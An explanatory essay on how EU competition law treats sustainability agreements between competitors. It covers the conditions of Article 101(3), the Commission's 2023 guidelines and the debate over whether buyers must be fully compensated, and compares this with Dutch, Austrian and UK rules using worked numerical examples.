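# Sustainability agreements between competitors and the fair-share-to-consumers test

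## How EU law judges agreements between competitors

A sustainability agreement is an agreement between competing firms to pursue an environmental or social goal, such as lower emissions, a living wage for farm workers or better conditions for animals. Such agreements can conflict with the purpose of competition law, which is to stop rivals from agreeing on matters they should compete over. If all washing machine makers agree to drop their least efficient models, households use less water and electricity, but people who wanted a cheap machine can no longer buy one.

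EU law judges agreements between competitors in two steps. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between firms that restrict competition. Article 101(3) exempts agreements that meet all four of its conditions, one of which is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. Most of the debate about sustainability agreements is over how much that condition requires and which people count as consumers. The European Commission, the EU's main competition authority, published its interpretation in 2023. Some critics find it too strict and others too lax.

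### What the ban covers

Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their trade associations and "concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. In a concerted practice, firms reach no agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of running the risks of competition. The treaty's examples include price fixing, sharing out markets, and limiting production, technical development or investment. A prohibited agreement is automatically void, so no party can enforce it.

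An agreement can be found illegal because of its object or because of its effects. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove its effects. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), an authority looks at the agreement's content, its aims, and its legal and economic setting. It then needs either reliable experience that agreements of this type do harm, or specific features of the agreement from which harm follows. It may consider the parties' intentions but does not have to prove them, and it does not have to show a direct link to consumer prices. The category is narrow because it relieves the authority of having to prove so much.

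A restriction by effect is unlawful only if someone shows that it harms competition in practice. They must compare the market with how it would have been without the agreement and find an appreciable negative effect on price, output, quality, variety or innovation. The result depends heavily on the parties' market power. The Commission generally does not act against competitors if their combined share is 10% or less of every relevant market, meaning the set of products and places within which buyers can switch. This allowance does not cover agreements that restrict competition by object, however small the firms are.

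Firms also remain liable if a government merely urged them to cooperate or made it easier for them to do so, even in pursuit of a public policy goal. They are not liable if a public authority compelled them to conclude the agreement or reinforced its effect.

### Proof and penalties

Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003), whoever alleges a breach of Article 101(1) must prove it. If they do, firms that rely on Article 101(3) must then prove that they meet its conditions. No authority has to approve an agreement first. Since 2004, firms have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements are lawful, and they bear the risk of being wrong.

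The Commission can fine a firm that breaks the rules, intentionally or through negligence, up to 10% of its total turnover in the preceding business year. This ceiling is based on everything the firm sells, even if the product at issue is a small part of its business, but the Commission must set the actual fine according to the gravity and duration of the breach. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a firm delays in obeying an order to stop. Alternatively, it can close a case without a fine by making commitments offered by the firms binding on them. National competition authorities and national courts also apply Article 101.

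The Commission adopted 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, or only about eleven a year, including cases against dominant firms under Article 102, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). The procedure may change. According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission planned to propose a revision of the regulation in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states to follow from 2027.

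### The four conditions of Article 101(3)

The European Commission illustrates the conditions with an invented case about washing machines, which an EU label sorts into energy classes A to H. All the producers, who together hold almost the whole market, agree to stop making and selling classes F to H within two years. These classes account for about 35% of sales, and their typical buyer will have to pay at least €40 to €70 more for a machine. The agreement reduces choice and raises the average price, so it probably breaches Article 101(1) and the producers need the exception.

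They must first show that the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress. The Commission reads this condition broadly enough to include cleaner technology, better products and more resilient supply chains, but it requires firms to substantiate their claims. Firms that claim to reduce water pollution, for example, have to explain how their agreement does so and estimate by how much. The washing-machine producers meet this condition because their agreement reduces the amount of electricity and water that the average machine on sale uses.

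The second condition is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, which the Commission takes to mean that buyers in the relevant market must be no worse off overall. Here the average buyer recovers the higher price through lower bills within one to two years. Nearly all buyers, including those who seldom do laundry, recover it within four years, and the machines last at least five. Buyers also share in the environmental gains.

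The next condition is indispensability, which requires that the producers had no practicable and less restrictive way to get the same benefits. They had tried advertising, but it failed because, according to studies in the example, shoppers find it hard to weigh years of smaller bills against a higher price today. The Commission concludes that neither a campaign nor a sustainability label would have achieved the same benefits. In its own analysis, it assesses indispensability before fair share, reasoning that the effects of an unnecessary restriction should not count when calculating what consumers gain and lose.

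Finally, the agreement must not allow the parties to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products. An agreement that covers a whole industry can satisfy this condition if the firms still compete hard on at least one thing that matters to buyers. The washing-machine producers have narrowed their range of models but still compete on price and innovation.

The facts in the example favour the producers, who have studies of consumer behaviour, evidence of a failed campaign, and savings that exceed the price increase well within the life of the machine. A real industry would have to gather that evidence itself, and its agreement would be unlawful if it failed any one of the conditions, however large the benefits.

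### From the guidelines of 2001 to Chapter 9

The Commission publishes guidelines to help firms with this assessment. They set out how the Commission will apply the law, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can interpret the treaty differently.

The Commission's 2001 guidelines on cooperation between competitors had a chapter on environmental agreements. The 2011 guidelines had none, so firms had to look for answers in the chapters on other forms of cooperation, chiefly the one on standards. At times the Commission seemed sceptical of such agreements. Murray (2023), in *Setting A Standard for Sustainability Guidance*, recalls that only a few years earlier it seemed to regard robust competition as the best guarantee of sustainable outcomes. The guidelines the Commission adopted on 1 June 2023 again have a separate chapter, as the law firm Luther notes. That chapter, Chapter 9,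 covers social as well as environmental goals.

Chapter 9 of the Horizontal Guidelines defines a sustainability agreement as any cooperation agreement between competitors that pursues a sustainability objective, whatever its form. The objectives include action on climate change and pollution, respect for human rights, living incomes, less food waste, healthier diets and animal welfare. Sustainability agreements are not a separate legal category, so a joint research project on energy-saving technology is still subject to the rules for research agreements. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new sustainability chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), the final text has more guidance than the draft of March 2022 on how Chapter 9 fits with the other chapters. If two chapters conflict, firms may generally rely on the one that favours them.

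Colangelo (2024) reads the chapter as cautiously confirming the Commission's traditional stance, with some room for broader kinds of benefit. This seems fair, since the four conditions are unchanged and the Commission states that firms cannot escape Article 101(1) simply by referring to a sustainability objective. The Court of Justice has accepted in a few cases that a restriction may fall outside the ban if it is inherent in pursuing a legitimate objective and proportionate to it. The Commission mentions those judgments in a footnote but does not build on them.

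The case for allowing sustainability agreements rests mainly on two economic ideas. One is the externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a sale. For instance, a driver who buys dirty fuel pays the filling station but not the people who breathe the exhaust.

First-mover disadvantage is the loss a firm suffers when it alone bears the cost of acting for the public good. For example, a company may pay to build demand for a greener product, and its rivals may then sell their own versions without having shared the expense.

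The Commission believes that governments should deal with sustainability problems first, through regulation, taxes or emissions trading, and that agreements between firms can then address whatever those measures leave unsolved.

### Four kinds of agreement outside the ban

Many sustainability agreements need no assessment under Article 101(3) because they do not affect price, quantity, quality, choice or innovation. The European Commission gives four examples and says the list is not exhaustive.

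- **Compliance with international treaties.** Competitors may agree to respect precise requirements in binding international treaties that a signatory state has not fully implemented or enforced, such as bans on child labour, on the logging of certain tropical woods or on particular pollutants. The agreement must actually oblige the firms, their suppliers or their distributors to comply, and compliance must be its only aim.
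- **Internal company conduct.** Firms may agree to remove single-use plastics from their own premises, to limit the temperature in their buildings or to print less.
- **Supplier databases.** Rivals may pool general information about which suppliers pay living wages or use sustainable processes, and about which distributors sell sustainably. The database must impose no duty to deal with anyone or to avoid anyone, and the firms should not reveal who their own current or future suppliers are.
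- **Awareness campaigns.** An industry may jointly inform customers about the environmental impact of what they consume, as long as the campaign does not become joint advertising for specific products.

The second and fourth categories require firms to change little about how they do business. The treaty category goes further because it allows competitors to make binding agreements to refuse certain goods altogether. But it applies only where states have already agreed a sufficiently precise rule, so it does not help firms that want to act before governments do.

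### The soft safe harbour for standards

Chapter 9 gives most space to sustainability standards, in which competitors agree on requirements that products or processes must meet, often with a label for those that comply. Standards can inform buyers and create markets for better products. They can also serve as cover for price coordination, shut out alternative standards or exclude particular competitors. The Commission therefore offers a soft safe harbour, a set of conditions under which it regards a standard as unlikely to restrict competition appreciably. There are six, and a standard has to meet them all:

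1. The process of developing the standard is transparent, and all interested competitors can take part.
2. Firms that do not wish to adopt the standard face no direct or indirect obligation to comply with it.
3. Participants may be bound to the standard as a minimum but remain free to go further.
4. Participants exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard objectively requires.
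5. Everyone has effective and non-discriminatory access to the result, including firms that want to join later.
6. Either the standard causes no significant increase in price or reduction in quality, or the participants' combined share is at most 20% of any relevant market that it affects.

Two further invented cases show how the alternatives in the sixth condition work. In one, breakfast cereal producers with 100% of the market agree to cut the excess packaging in their boxes from around 15% to no more than 3%. Their costs fall, the wholesale price drops by about 0.5%, and the standard qualifies even though it covers the whole market. In the other, fruit traders set up a fair-trade label that guarantees living wages and no child labour. The labelled fruit costs more, but the traders' market shares range from 12% for pineapples to 20% for mangoes, and they remain free to sell other fruit.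 The 20% limit applies to everything the participants sell in the market, including goods without the label.

The harbour is "soft" in two ways. Authorities can still intervene if a standard that meets the conditions turns out to restrict competition, for example because several such standards together push up prices. And a standard that misses a condition is not presumed unlawful, but needs an individual assessment and may be found lawful. In another of the Commission's examples, clothing sellers agree to buy only from producers that respect minimum wage levels. Their label covers 85% of clothing sold in the EU, but estimates of the effect on prices are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the Commission finds no breach.

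The safe harbour does not cover a standard that is both costly and widely adopted. This is a serious limit, because the hardest problems tend to require such standards. The Commission acknowledges that sustainability standards often raise prices. It also points out that if only two of ten washing-machine producers gave up their polluting models, customers could switch to the other eight and pollution would hardly fall. An industry that wants to end a harmful practice where doing so is expensive will usually have to rely on an individual assessment, and often on Article 101(3).

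Agreements that limit the participants' output of the products concerned do not count as sustainability standards, so they cannot use the safe harbour. The distinction is hard to apply because the Commission lists agreements to phase out unsustainable products as examples of standards, even though a phase-out ends the output of those products. The Commission offers no test for telling the two kinds of agreement apart.

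A green purpose has some bearing on whether an agreement restricts competition by object. If the firms can substantiate that sustainability is their main aim, and this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the authority has to examine its effects. A system for monitoring whether participants keep to the standard counts in their favour. But the Commission does not accept this argument where the agreement disguises price fixing, market sharing, or a limit on output or innovation. Competitors may not agree on how to pass the cost of a standard on to customers, jointly pressure outsiders to stop selling products that fall short of it, or agree to develop their technology no further than the law requires. The Commission's precedent for the last of these rules is its Car Emissions decision of July 2021, against German carmakers that had colluded over technology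 for cleaning diesel exhaust.

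## The view that buyers in the affected market must be fully compensated

The European Commission reads "fair share" to mean that buyers in the relevant market must be no worse off overall, which amounts to full compensation. This protects the people who pay for a restriction, but it also means an agreement can fail the test even if society as a whole gains far more than the buyers lose.

The main argument for this view is that elected governments, not companies, should decide when to take money from one group to benefit another. A government that taxes fuel to clean the air answers to voters and can help the people least able to pay, while fuel companies that jointly raise their prices for the same purpose answer to their shareholders. On behalf of Europe's consumer organisations, BEUC (2022) argues in *Horizontal Block Exemption Regulations and Horizontal Guidelines* that elected governments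 have the legitimacy to weigh one group's gains against another's losses, and that competition authorities have no such mandate beyond what the law gives them. BEUC adds that most companies aim to maximise profit, so an agreement between them will put their own interests before the public's.

Requiring full compensation also makes false claims harder to sustain, because firms must show a gain to their own customers, who are identifiable and know what they paid. Without that requirement, an agreement that costs its buyers €30 million would look worthwhile if it brought 400 million people a benefit of ten cents each. A benefit that small is easy to claim, and hardly anyone would notice if it were missing.

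Neither argument implies that benefits to other people are worthless. Both imply that someone other than the firms should decide who pays for them.

### The rule of 2004

The rule in its present form dates from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004). Article 81(3) is now Article 101(3). "Consumers" means the parties' customers and all later buyers of the product, including wholesalers, retailers and manufacturers that use it as an input. If prices rise, better quality or other benefits must fully make up for the increase. Consumers need not share in every gain from the agreement, as long as the benefits they receive cover their loss.

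The Commission looks at the overall effect on consumers in the relevant market, so an agreement can pass even if some individual buyers lose. However, benefits to buyers in one market normally cannot offset harm to buyers in another. The Commission makes an exception where the two markets are related and the consumers who gain are substantially the same as those who lose. It later based its treatment of environmental benefits on this exception.

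Firms must discount future benefits at a rate that reflects inflation and lost interest, because saving €100 today is worth more than saving €100 in a year. The longer buyers wait, the larger the eventual benefit has to be, since it must also cover what they lose in the meantime. This is a particular difficulty for environmental agreements, which may raise prices immediately but improve air or soil only years later. Delivering benefits sooner can also count in an agreement's favour. In one of the Commission's examples, two manufacturers bring a much safer tyre to market three years early but gain enough market power to raise prices by 5%. The Commission considers that the early access probably outweighs the price rise.

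The size of the restriction determines how closely an authority must examine an agreement. If the restriction is slight and the gains are substantial, a detailed analysis of fair share is normally unnecessary. If the restriction is severe and the savings are small, the agreement is very unlikely to pass. If both are large, the European Commission calls for careful analysis and warns that firms without effective competition have less reason to keep improving. Buyers may therefore lose over time what they gained at first.

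It is hard to know how this works in practice because the Commission has not based an individual decision on Article 101(3) since 2004, as Bellis (2023) points out in *The Undue Reliance on Article 101(3) TFEU in the Assessment of Sustainability*. Before then it exempted individual agreements, but according to Bellis, a competition lawyer, it checked the four conditions quickly and without elaborate economic analysis. Firms therefore have a detailed method but no decision in which the Commission used it to approve an agreement.

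### Gains in a connected market

The Court of Justice considered benefits in other markets in a case about Mastercard's interchange fees. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2014) explains that a retailer indirectly pays such a fee to the cardholder's bank whenever a customer pays by card. The fees restricted competition on the merchants' side of the system. Mastercard and a bank that supported it argued that the fees benefited cardholders and that the EU's lower court had wrongly ignored this.

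In *MasterCard and Others v Commission* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that a card system serves two connected groups, cardholders and merchants, so an assessment must in principle include the benefits to both. But gains to cardholders could not justify the fees by themselves. Merchants, who bore the harm, also had to receive appreciable benefits, particularly because the two groups were not substantially the same people. Mastercard had not proved any such benefits, so the Court did not need to examine what cardholders gained.

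The Commission cites this judgment to support its position, but the judgment does not fully establish it. The Court added that if merchants had gained appreciably, though not enough to cover their loss, the combined benefits to merchants and cardholders could have justified the fees. Merchants had to benefit too, but not necessarily as much as cardholders. Read literally, the judgment requires a real gain for the harmed group but not necessarily full compensation.

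The Dutch competition authority had relied on the case law to argue for a lower threshold. BEUC replies that the passage concerns the first condition of Article 101(3), under which an agreement must produce benefits that make up for its disadvantages, and that fair share is a separate condition. In the Mastercard case, the Commission maintained that a fair share must at least go to the customers the restriction harms. The Court did not say whether that share has to cover their whole loss.

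### Which users must gain

A later case concerned the rules of FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies. The rules required their prior approval for any new competition between clubs and reserved the marketing of match rights to them. A company planning a rival league challenged the rules, and a national court asked the Court of Justice whether the rules could qualify for the exception.

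The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/21 European Superleague Company* (2023) that the benefits must have a positive impact on all users in the markets concerned, whether traders, intermediate consumers or end consumers. The national court had to examine the effect on each category, including national associations, clubs, players, spectators and television viewers. This seems stricter than the Commission's approach, which requires only that the overall effect on consumers be neutral. An agreement that more than compensated households but left retailers worse off might meet the Commission's requirement and still fail in court.

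The Court was more generous about who can be a user. FIFA and UEFA argued that income from the central sale of rights supports amateur clubs, women's football and young players, and ultimately benefits viewers and citizens involved in the amateur game. The Court found this convincing at first sight, although amateur clubs do not buy broadcasting rights and would hardly count as customers under the 2004 guidelines. It did not include the general public, and everyone it listed has some connection with football.

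The court also required proof that the profit for each category of user was "real and concrete", and a laudable aim did not excuse the associations from showing "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains". The European Commission had been more lenient six months earlier. Where firms lack the data to quantify the benefits, it is willing to consider other evidence of a clearly identifiable, more than marginal benefit to buyers. A firm that relies on such evidence risks a court requiring figures.

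### Three kinds of benefit

Section 9.4 of the 2023 guidelines keeps the 2004 rule and applies it to sustainability agreements. The European Commission distinguishes three kinds of benefit to buyers, and firms can rely on any one of them or add them together.

Use value is what a buyer gains from using the product. Vegetables grown with organic fertiliser may taste better or be healthier, and a product may last longer if its maker replaces plastic with a more durable material. A lower price counts too. If detergent makers all switch to concentrated liquid in smaller bottles, they spend less on materials, transport and storage, and the saving for customers may outweigh the loss of choice.

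Non-use value is what the buyer would pay for the product's good effects on others. Some people choose a washing liquid because it pollutes water less, or furniture made from sustainably grown wood because they want to stop deforestation. These effects count because the buyer cares about them. Firms can measure non-use value by finding out how much more customers would pay, for instance through surveys. They must show what their customers prefer and not assume that customers share the firms' priorities.

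Survey figures on what consumers will pay can be unreliable. BEUC compares two surveys from 2020. In its own survey of eleven countries, only one in five consumers was willing to spend more on sustainable food, while in an EU poll, 66% said they would pay 10% more for farm products with a limited carbon footprint.

Collective benefits reach a wider group than the buyers, whether or not the buyers care about them. Someone who pays extra for a product made with cleaner technology bears the whole extra cost but enjoys only a tiny part of the benefit of cleaner air. Many people will therefore refuse to pay extra, even if they would all be better off if everyone did. An agreement to phase out the dirty technology can solve this problem. Collective benefits are likely to be the largest type of benefit from any agreement on pollution, and the Commission has special requirements for them.

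### How firms prove a collective benefit

Firms that want to rely on collective benefits must be able to do four things:

1. Describe the benefits clearly and provide evidence that they have occurred or are likely to occur.
2. Define clearly who the beneficiaries are.
3. Show that the buyers in the relevant market substantially overlap with the beneficiaries or form part of them.
4. Show that the buyers' share of the collective benefits, together with any use value and non-use value, outweighs the harm to those buyers.

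The European Commission uses motor fuel as an example of a collective benefit that can count towards consumers' fair share. If fuel companies agreed to sell only a less polluting fuel, they would first estimate how much pollution would fall. Reports from public authorities or recognised academic bodies would be especially useful for this. As with washing machines, most sellers would probably have to take part, because drivers could otherwise switch to sellers outside the agreement. The citizens who breathe the cleaner air would benefit, and they overlap substantially with drivers, who are citizens too. The companies would then have to value the drivers' share of the benefit and compare it with the price rise.

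The Commission's contrasting example is clothing made of cotton that needs less water and fertiliser. The environmental benefits occur where the cotton grows, and few of the people who buy the clothes are likely to live there. The agreement therefore fails at the third step, and these benefits do not count as collective benefits. They can count only as non-use value, to the extent that shoppers would pay more for sustainable cotton.

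### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much depends on the overlap. An agreement raises the price by €3 for each of 10 million buyers, so the harm is €30 million. (A real assessment would also count the loss to people who stop buying.) The use value is €8 million and the non-use value €9 million. The agreement also gives 50 million residents cleaner air worth €2 each, or €100 million in total.

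| € million | All 10 million buyers are residents | Only 2 million buyers are residents |
|---|---|---|
| Use value | 8 | 8 |
| Non-use value | 9 | 9 |
| Buyers' share of the cleaner air | 20 | 4 |
| Total benefit to buyers | 37 | 21 |
| Harm to buyers | 30 | 30 |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

In both versions, society gains €87 million after subtracting the harm, provided that the three benefits are separate. The price rise and air quality are also the same, and the versions differ only in where the buyers live. The agreement would pass only if at least 6.5 million of the buyers were residents.

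The failing version may fall further short than the table shows. The Commission has not said what proportion of buyers makes an overlap substantial, but two million out of ten million is probably not enough. In that case the €4 million would not count, and the buyers' benefits would come to €17 million against a harm of €30 million.

The passing version would narrowly fail if the cleaner air arrived ten years after the price rise and its value were discounted at 5% a year. The buyers' share would fall from €20 million to about €12.3 million, reducing their total benefit to €29.3 million.

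Even without a delay, some buyers lose. The average buyer pays €3 and receives benefits worth €3.70, made up of 80 cents in use value, 90 cents in non-use value and €2 in cleaner air. A buyer who gets the average use value but cares nothing about the effects on others receives only €2.80. That buyer loses 20 cents, but the agreement still passes because buyers as a group gain.

### Counting the same benefit twice

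The €9 million of non-use value may overlap with the €20 million of cleaner air, although the calculation treats them as separate. Suppose a survey asks drivers how much more they would pay for a fuel that pollutes less. A driver who answers "90 cents" may be thinking partly of strangers and partly of the air their own family breathes. The family's air would then be counted twice, once as non-use value and once as a collective benefit. If more than €7 million of the €9 million were double-counted in this way, the agreement would fail.

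The European Commission makes this mistake easy because it cites less polluting fuel as an example of both non-use value and collective benefits. It lets firms add the different kinds of benefit together but gives them no method for keeping the amounts separate.

BEUC saw a related problem in the 2022 draft, which used pollution as an example of all three kinds of benefit. It also questioned why firms had to show willingness to pay for non-use value but not for use value, when the Commission regarded the two as economically the same. It suggested limiting non-use value to cases where the benefits fall only on people outside the relevant market, which would include sustainable cotton but exclude cleaner air in the drivers' own cities. This would remove most of the risk of double counting, but the final guidelines still use fuel for both purposes.

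### Where BEUC would relax the rule

BEUC holds that consumers should not bear the cost of businesses' sustainability agreements, and it supports the Commission's general approach. It wants authorities to apply the conditions on indispensability and remaining competition strictly, and it prefers legislation to agreements between firms.

Yet BEUC would make an exception for recognised environmental benefits that are global in reach, where it would accept that buyers receive a "material share" of the benefits and not necessarily full compensation. It reasons that people who do not use a polluting product otherwise have to bear part of the harm it causes. The exception would not automatically extend to better working conditions or purely local environmental effects, so the agreement that fails in the worked example would probably still fail.

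This concession is significant because it comes from an organisation that represents the people full compensation protects. Some national authorities and legislatures have gone further in the same direction.

### Is the overlap rule arbitrary?

In *Revised draft Horizontal Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*, a submission written with the environmental law group ClientEarth, Holmes (2022) makes the broader objection that the Commission's approach draws geographic and social boundaries around problems for which everyone shares responsibility. If cleaner air in Europe counts as a benefit, cleaner air elsewhere should count as well.

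Climate change shows how restrictive the approach can be. Suppose that the €100 million benefit in the worked example came from lower greenhouse gas emissions and was spread evenly over 8 billion people. The 10 million buyers would together receive €125,000, or just over one cent each. Bellis points to a footnote in which the Commission states that a substantial overlap is less likely when benefits are dispersed among a large section of society. This is puzzling, because a benefit that reaches everybody also reaches every buyer. The difficulty is that the buyers' share is small, which firms have to deal with at the fourth step anyway.

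Holmes also argues that full compensation conflicts with the EU treaty's principle that the polluter should pay, and in effect replaces it with a rule that the polluter must benefit. The worked example supports this complaint, because requiring full compensation protects buyers most when most of the damage from their purchases falls on other people. The fewer buyers live in the polluted area, the larger that share of the damage is, and the less likely an agreement to reduce the damage is to pass.

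The European Commission replies that the exception must serve the purpose of the competition rules, which is to protect competition for the benefit of consumers. It does not think this ignores society, because buyers are members of society and their share of a large public benefit may be enough to compensate them. Where buyers do not share in the benefit, firms can still rely on what buyers would pay to help others, and governments can regulate. The Commission intends to give more guidance on measuring collective benefits once it has experience of real cases.

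This is a reasonable defence of full compensation. If the aim is to protect buyers, the result will depend on who the buyers are. The argument is a weaker defence of substantial overlap as a separate requirement, since the fourth step already limits the calculation to the buyers' own share. Suppose the price rise in the failing example were €2, making the harm €20 million. The buyers would receive €21 million in benefits, including €4 million of cleaner air, and be better off as a group. The agreement would still fail if the overlap was too small for the €4 million to count. The Commission does not otherwise require that each buyer gain, only that buyers as a whole do not lose, which weakens the argument that the requirement protects the eight million buyers who pay for air they do not breathe.

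## The view that benefits to society as a whole should count

Critics of full compensation would count an agreement's benefits to everyone, including people who never buy the product. An agreement could pass if the total outweighed the harm to buyers, even if buyers themselves ended up worse off. In the worked example, all €100 million of cleaner air would count wherever the buyers live, so both versions would pass, with benefits of €117 million against harm of €30 million. They would pass even if the air improved only after ten years, since the cleaner air would still have a present value of about €61 million at a discount rate of 5%.

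The Netherlands, Austria and the United Kingdom have each adopted a limited form of this view. Their rules cover only environmental benefits, although some of the arguments for them would also apply to other benefits.

### Buyers as polluters

People who buy a polluting product help to cause the pollution. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) made this point in a legal memo of September 2021, which Holmes quotes with approval in the submission with ClientEarth. Buyers can choose to change their behaviour, while everyone else suffers from the pollution and cannot make them change. On this view, it is unfair to block an agreement to reduce the pollution on the ground that it does not fully compensate the buyers whose demand made it necessary.

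Holmes (2020), in *Climate change, sustainability, and competition law*, makes a similar argument about prices. Externalities may fall on underpaid workers abroad, taxpayers who pay to clean a river, or future generations. If the price rises because the product no longer imposes those costs, buyers lose a discount that others were paying for. Holmes would take this into account when deciding what share of the benefits is fair.

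The argument is stronger for taxes than for agreements. A government can set a tax according to the damage pollution causes and spend the proceeds on the public. When firms agree to use a more expensive process, they choose the process and collect the higher price, and part of the increase may be profit. Holmes relies on the other conditions of Article 101(3), especially indispensability, to prevent abuse. He accepts that an agreement to pass environmental charges on to consumers would almost always be unlawful.

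### What the treaties require

Holmes's 2020 article relies on the opening provisions of the EU treaties. Under Article 11 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, environmental protection requirements "must be integrated" into the Union's policies and activities. Article 7 requires the Union to keep its policies consistent with one another, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also calls for a high level of environmental protection. None of these provisions makes an exception for competition policy. The term "consumer welfare", the standard the Commission uses to explain its approach, does not appear in the treaties. Holmes concludes that where Article 101(3) can be read in two ways, authorities should choose the reading that does more for the climate and sustainability.

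There is some precedent for a broad reading. In its CECED decision of 1999, the Commission exempted an agreement to stop making the least efficient washing machines, although the producers and importers had about 95% of European sales and prices could rise by up to 19%. It found that the environmental results for society would give consumers a fair share "even if no benefits accrued to individual purchasers". Those purchasers also saved on their electricity bills, however, so the Commission did not need this reasoning. In 2002 the EU's lower court accepted, in a case about shipping companies, that benefits could count without a specific link to the relevant market. But in 2014, in the Mastercard case, the Court of Justice insisted that the group bearing the harm must gain appreciably too.

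The treaties only partly support Holmes. Article 11 obliges the Commission to take the environment into account but does not specify how much weight it should have, or whether to relax any of the four conditions. The Commission can reply that it already counts the benefit of cleaner air to buyers. The EU courts have also been less supportive than the Commission. Galli and Santoni (2026), in *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields*, cite a review by Iacovides and Stylianou of 4,048 decisions, opinions and speeches from 1960 to 2022, which found support for sustainability as a goal of competition law in 83% of the relevant Commission decisions but only 29% of the relevant EU court decisions.

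### Why "fair" need not mean "full"

Article 101(3) requires that consumers receive "a fair share of the resulting benefit" and does not mention compensation. If buyers must be fully compensated, their share depends on how much they lose, so it can be almost any size, and it is hard to see why such different shares would all be "fair". If an agreement costs buyers €1 million and produces benefits of €500 million, they need only 0.2% of the benefits. If it costs them €30 million and produces €40 million, they need 75%.

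The ACM offers an alternative in *What is a fair share for consumers in Article 101(3) TFEU?*, its summary of the 2021 memo. It concludes from the Mastercard judgment and an earlier judgment about the drug company GlaxoSmithKline that benefits to other consumers can count towards a fair share for consumers overall. The buyers who bear the harm must receive "appreciable objective advantages", but these need not cover their whole loss.

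This fits the wording of the treaty better than full compensation does, but it is less precise, because the ACM's summary gives no threshold for an appreciable advantage. In the version of the worked example that failed, buyers recover €21 million of the €30 million they lose, which would presumably be enough. An agreement that benefited only the climate would be harder to defend. When the €100 million was spread over the world's population, each buyer received about one cent, which few people would call appreciable.

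### The Dutch drafts and the policy rule

The ACM first proposed a lower threshold in draft guidelines of July 2020 and kept it in the second draft of its *Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements* in January 2021. It separated "environmental-damage agreements", which reduce the harm that production does to the environment, from all other sustainability agreements. Buyers had to receive full compensation under an agreement on animal welfare or working conditions, but not under an environmental-damage agreement that efficiently helped to meet a national or international standard or a concrete policy goal. The ACM reasoned that buyers' demand creates the problem and that buyers enjoy the same benefits as the rest of society.

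The ACM hoped that the European Commission would adopt this approach, but the Commission continued to require full compensation for consumers. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Sustainability and Competition* (2023), the ACM then scaled back its ambitions in line with the Commission's guidance. Rosenboom (2024) reports that the ACM's approach will align with the Commission's.

The ACM's policy rule of October 2023 still departs from the Commission's guidelines in two situations, as the legal publisher Conventus Law points out. One is where firms agree to comply with a binding national or European rule that the authorities have not fully implemented or enforced. The other is where firms pursue environmental goals and buyers are not fully compensated. The ACM now presents its tolerance mainly as a decision about which agreements to take action against, whereas the drafts presented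 it as an interpretation of fair share. This gives firms less protection because, as Galli and Santoni note, such guidance binds the authority that issues it but not the courts or other authorities.

### Austria's statute

Austria amended its Cartel Act in 2021 so that consumers are deemed to receive a fair share if the benefits "contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy". Firms that meet this test do not have to show that their buyers gain anything, but they must still meet the other three conditions.

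The Austrian competition authority's 2022 guidelines list the kinds of benefit that qualify, including climate protection, the move to a circular economy, biodiversity protection and the responsible use of natural resources. The authority expressly excludes social benefits. Galli and Santoni suggest that this narrow definition may be easier for an authority with limited resources to apply.

On paper, the Austrian rule is the most generous of the three regimes, since even the Dutch drafts expected buyers to share in the benefits. But it changes only Austrian law. If an agreement may affect trade between member states, Article 101 also applies, and a national statute cannot override the treaty. Firms can therefore rely safely on the Austrian rule only for local agreements, which are rare in large industries.

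### The UK rule for climate agreements

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treats most environmental agreements much as the Commission does, counting only the buyers' share of the benefits. Under its *Green agreements guidance* of October 2023, however, the CMA may consider the benefits to all UK consumers if an agreement helps to combat climate change. The other conditions for an exemption still apply.

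The CMA's *Draft guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (February 2023) gives the example of delivery companies that agree to switch to electric vans. They could count the whole reduction in carbon dioxide without having to work out how much of the benefit goes to people who order parcels. Other examples of climate agreements include phasing out a production process that emits carbon dioxide and refusing to finance or insure fossil fuel producers.

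The final guidance defines climate change agreements more broadly. The CMA dropped a reference to the UK's binding climate targets from the definition, as the law firm Ashurst explains in *New UK Green Agreements Guidance published*. It also added a category of "mixed agreements", which Stephenson Harwood's *A "green" light or a cautious approach* describes as producing both climate and other environmental benefits. Only the climate benefits qualify for the wider count. The worked example concerns ordinary air pollution, so the version with only two million resident buyers would still fail in the UK.

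If firms have to take the phrase "all UK consumers" literally, they can count only a small part of a climate benefit. The UK has just under 1% of the world's population, so if a benefit worth €100 million were spread evenly over the world, UK residents would receive less than €1 million of it, far below the €30 million of harm in the example. The CMA's draft seems to avoid this result by allowing firms to value emission cuts at a carbon price, such as the one in the UK's emissions trading scheme. This price applies to each tonne of carbon dioxide, whoever benefits from the reduction, so in practice the rule may count nearly the whole climate benefit, including the part that goes to people abroad.

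### What the authorities have cleared

In the Dutch case that came closest to using the broad test, electricity and gas grid operators wanted to use a common price for carbon dioxide when deciding on investments. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Dutch regulator actively facilitating sustainability developments* (2022) reports that the ACM classed this as an environmental-damage agreement in a single sentence, without giving reasons. The ACM then reasoned that because carbon dioxide harms society as a whole, reducing it sufficiently benefits consumers in the market. The case was a weak test of the rule, because grid operators have regional monopolies and barely compete with one another.

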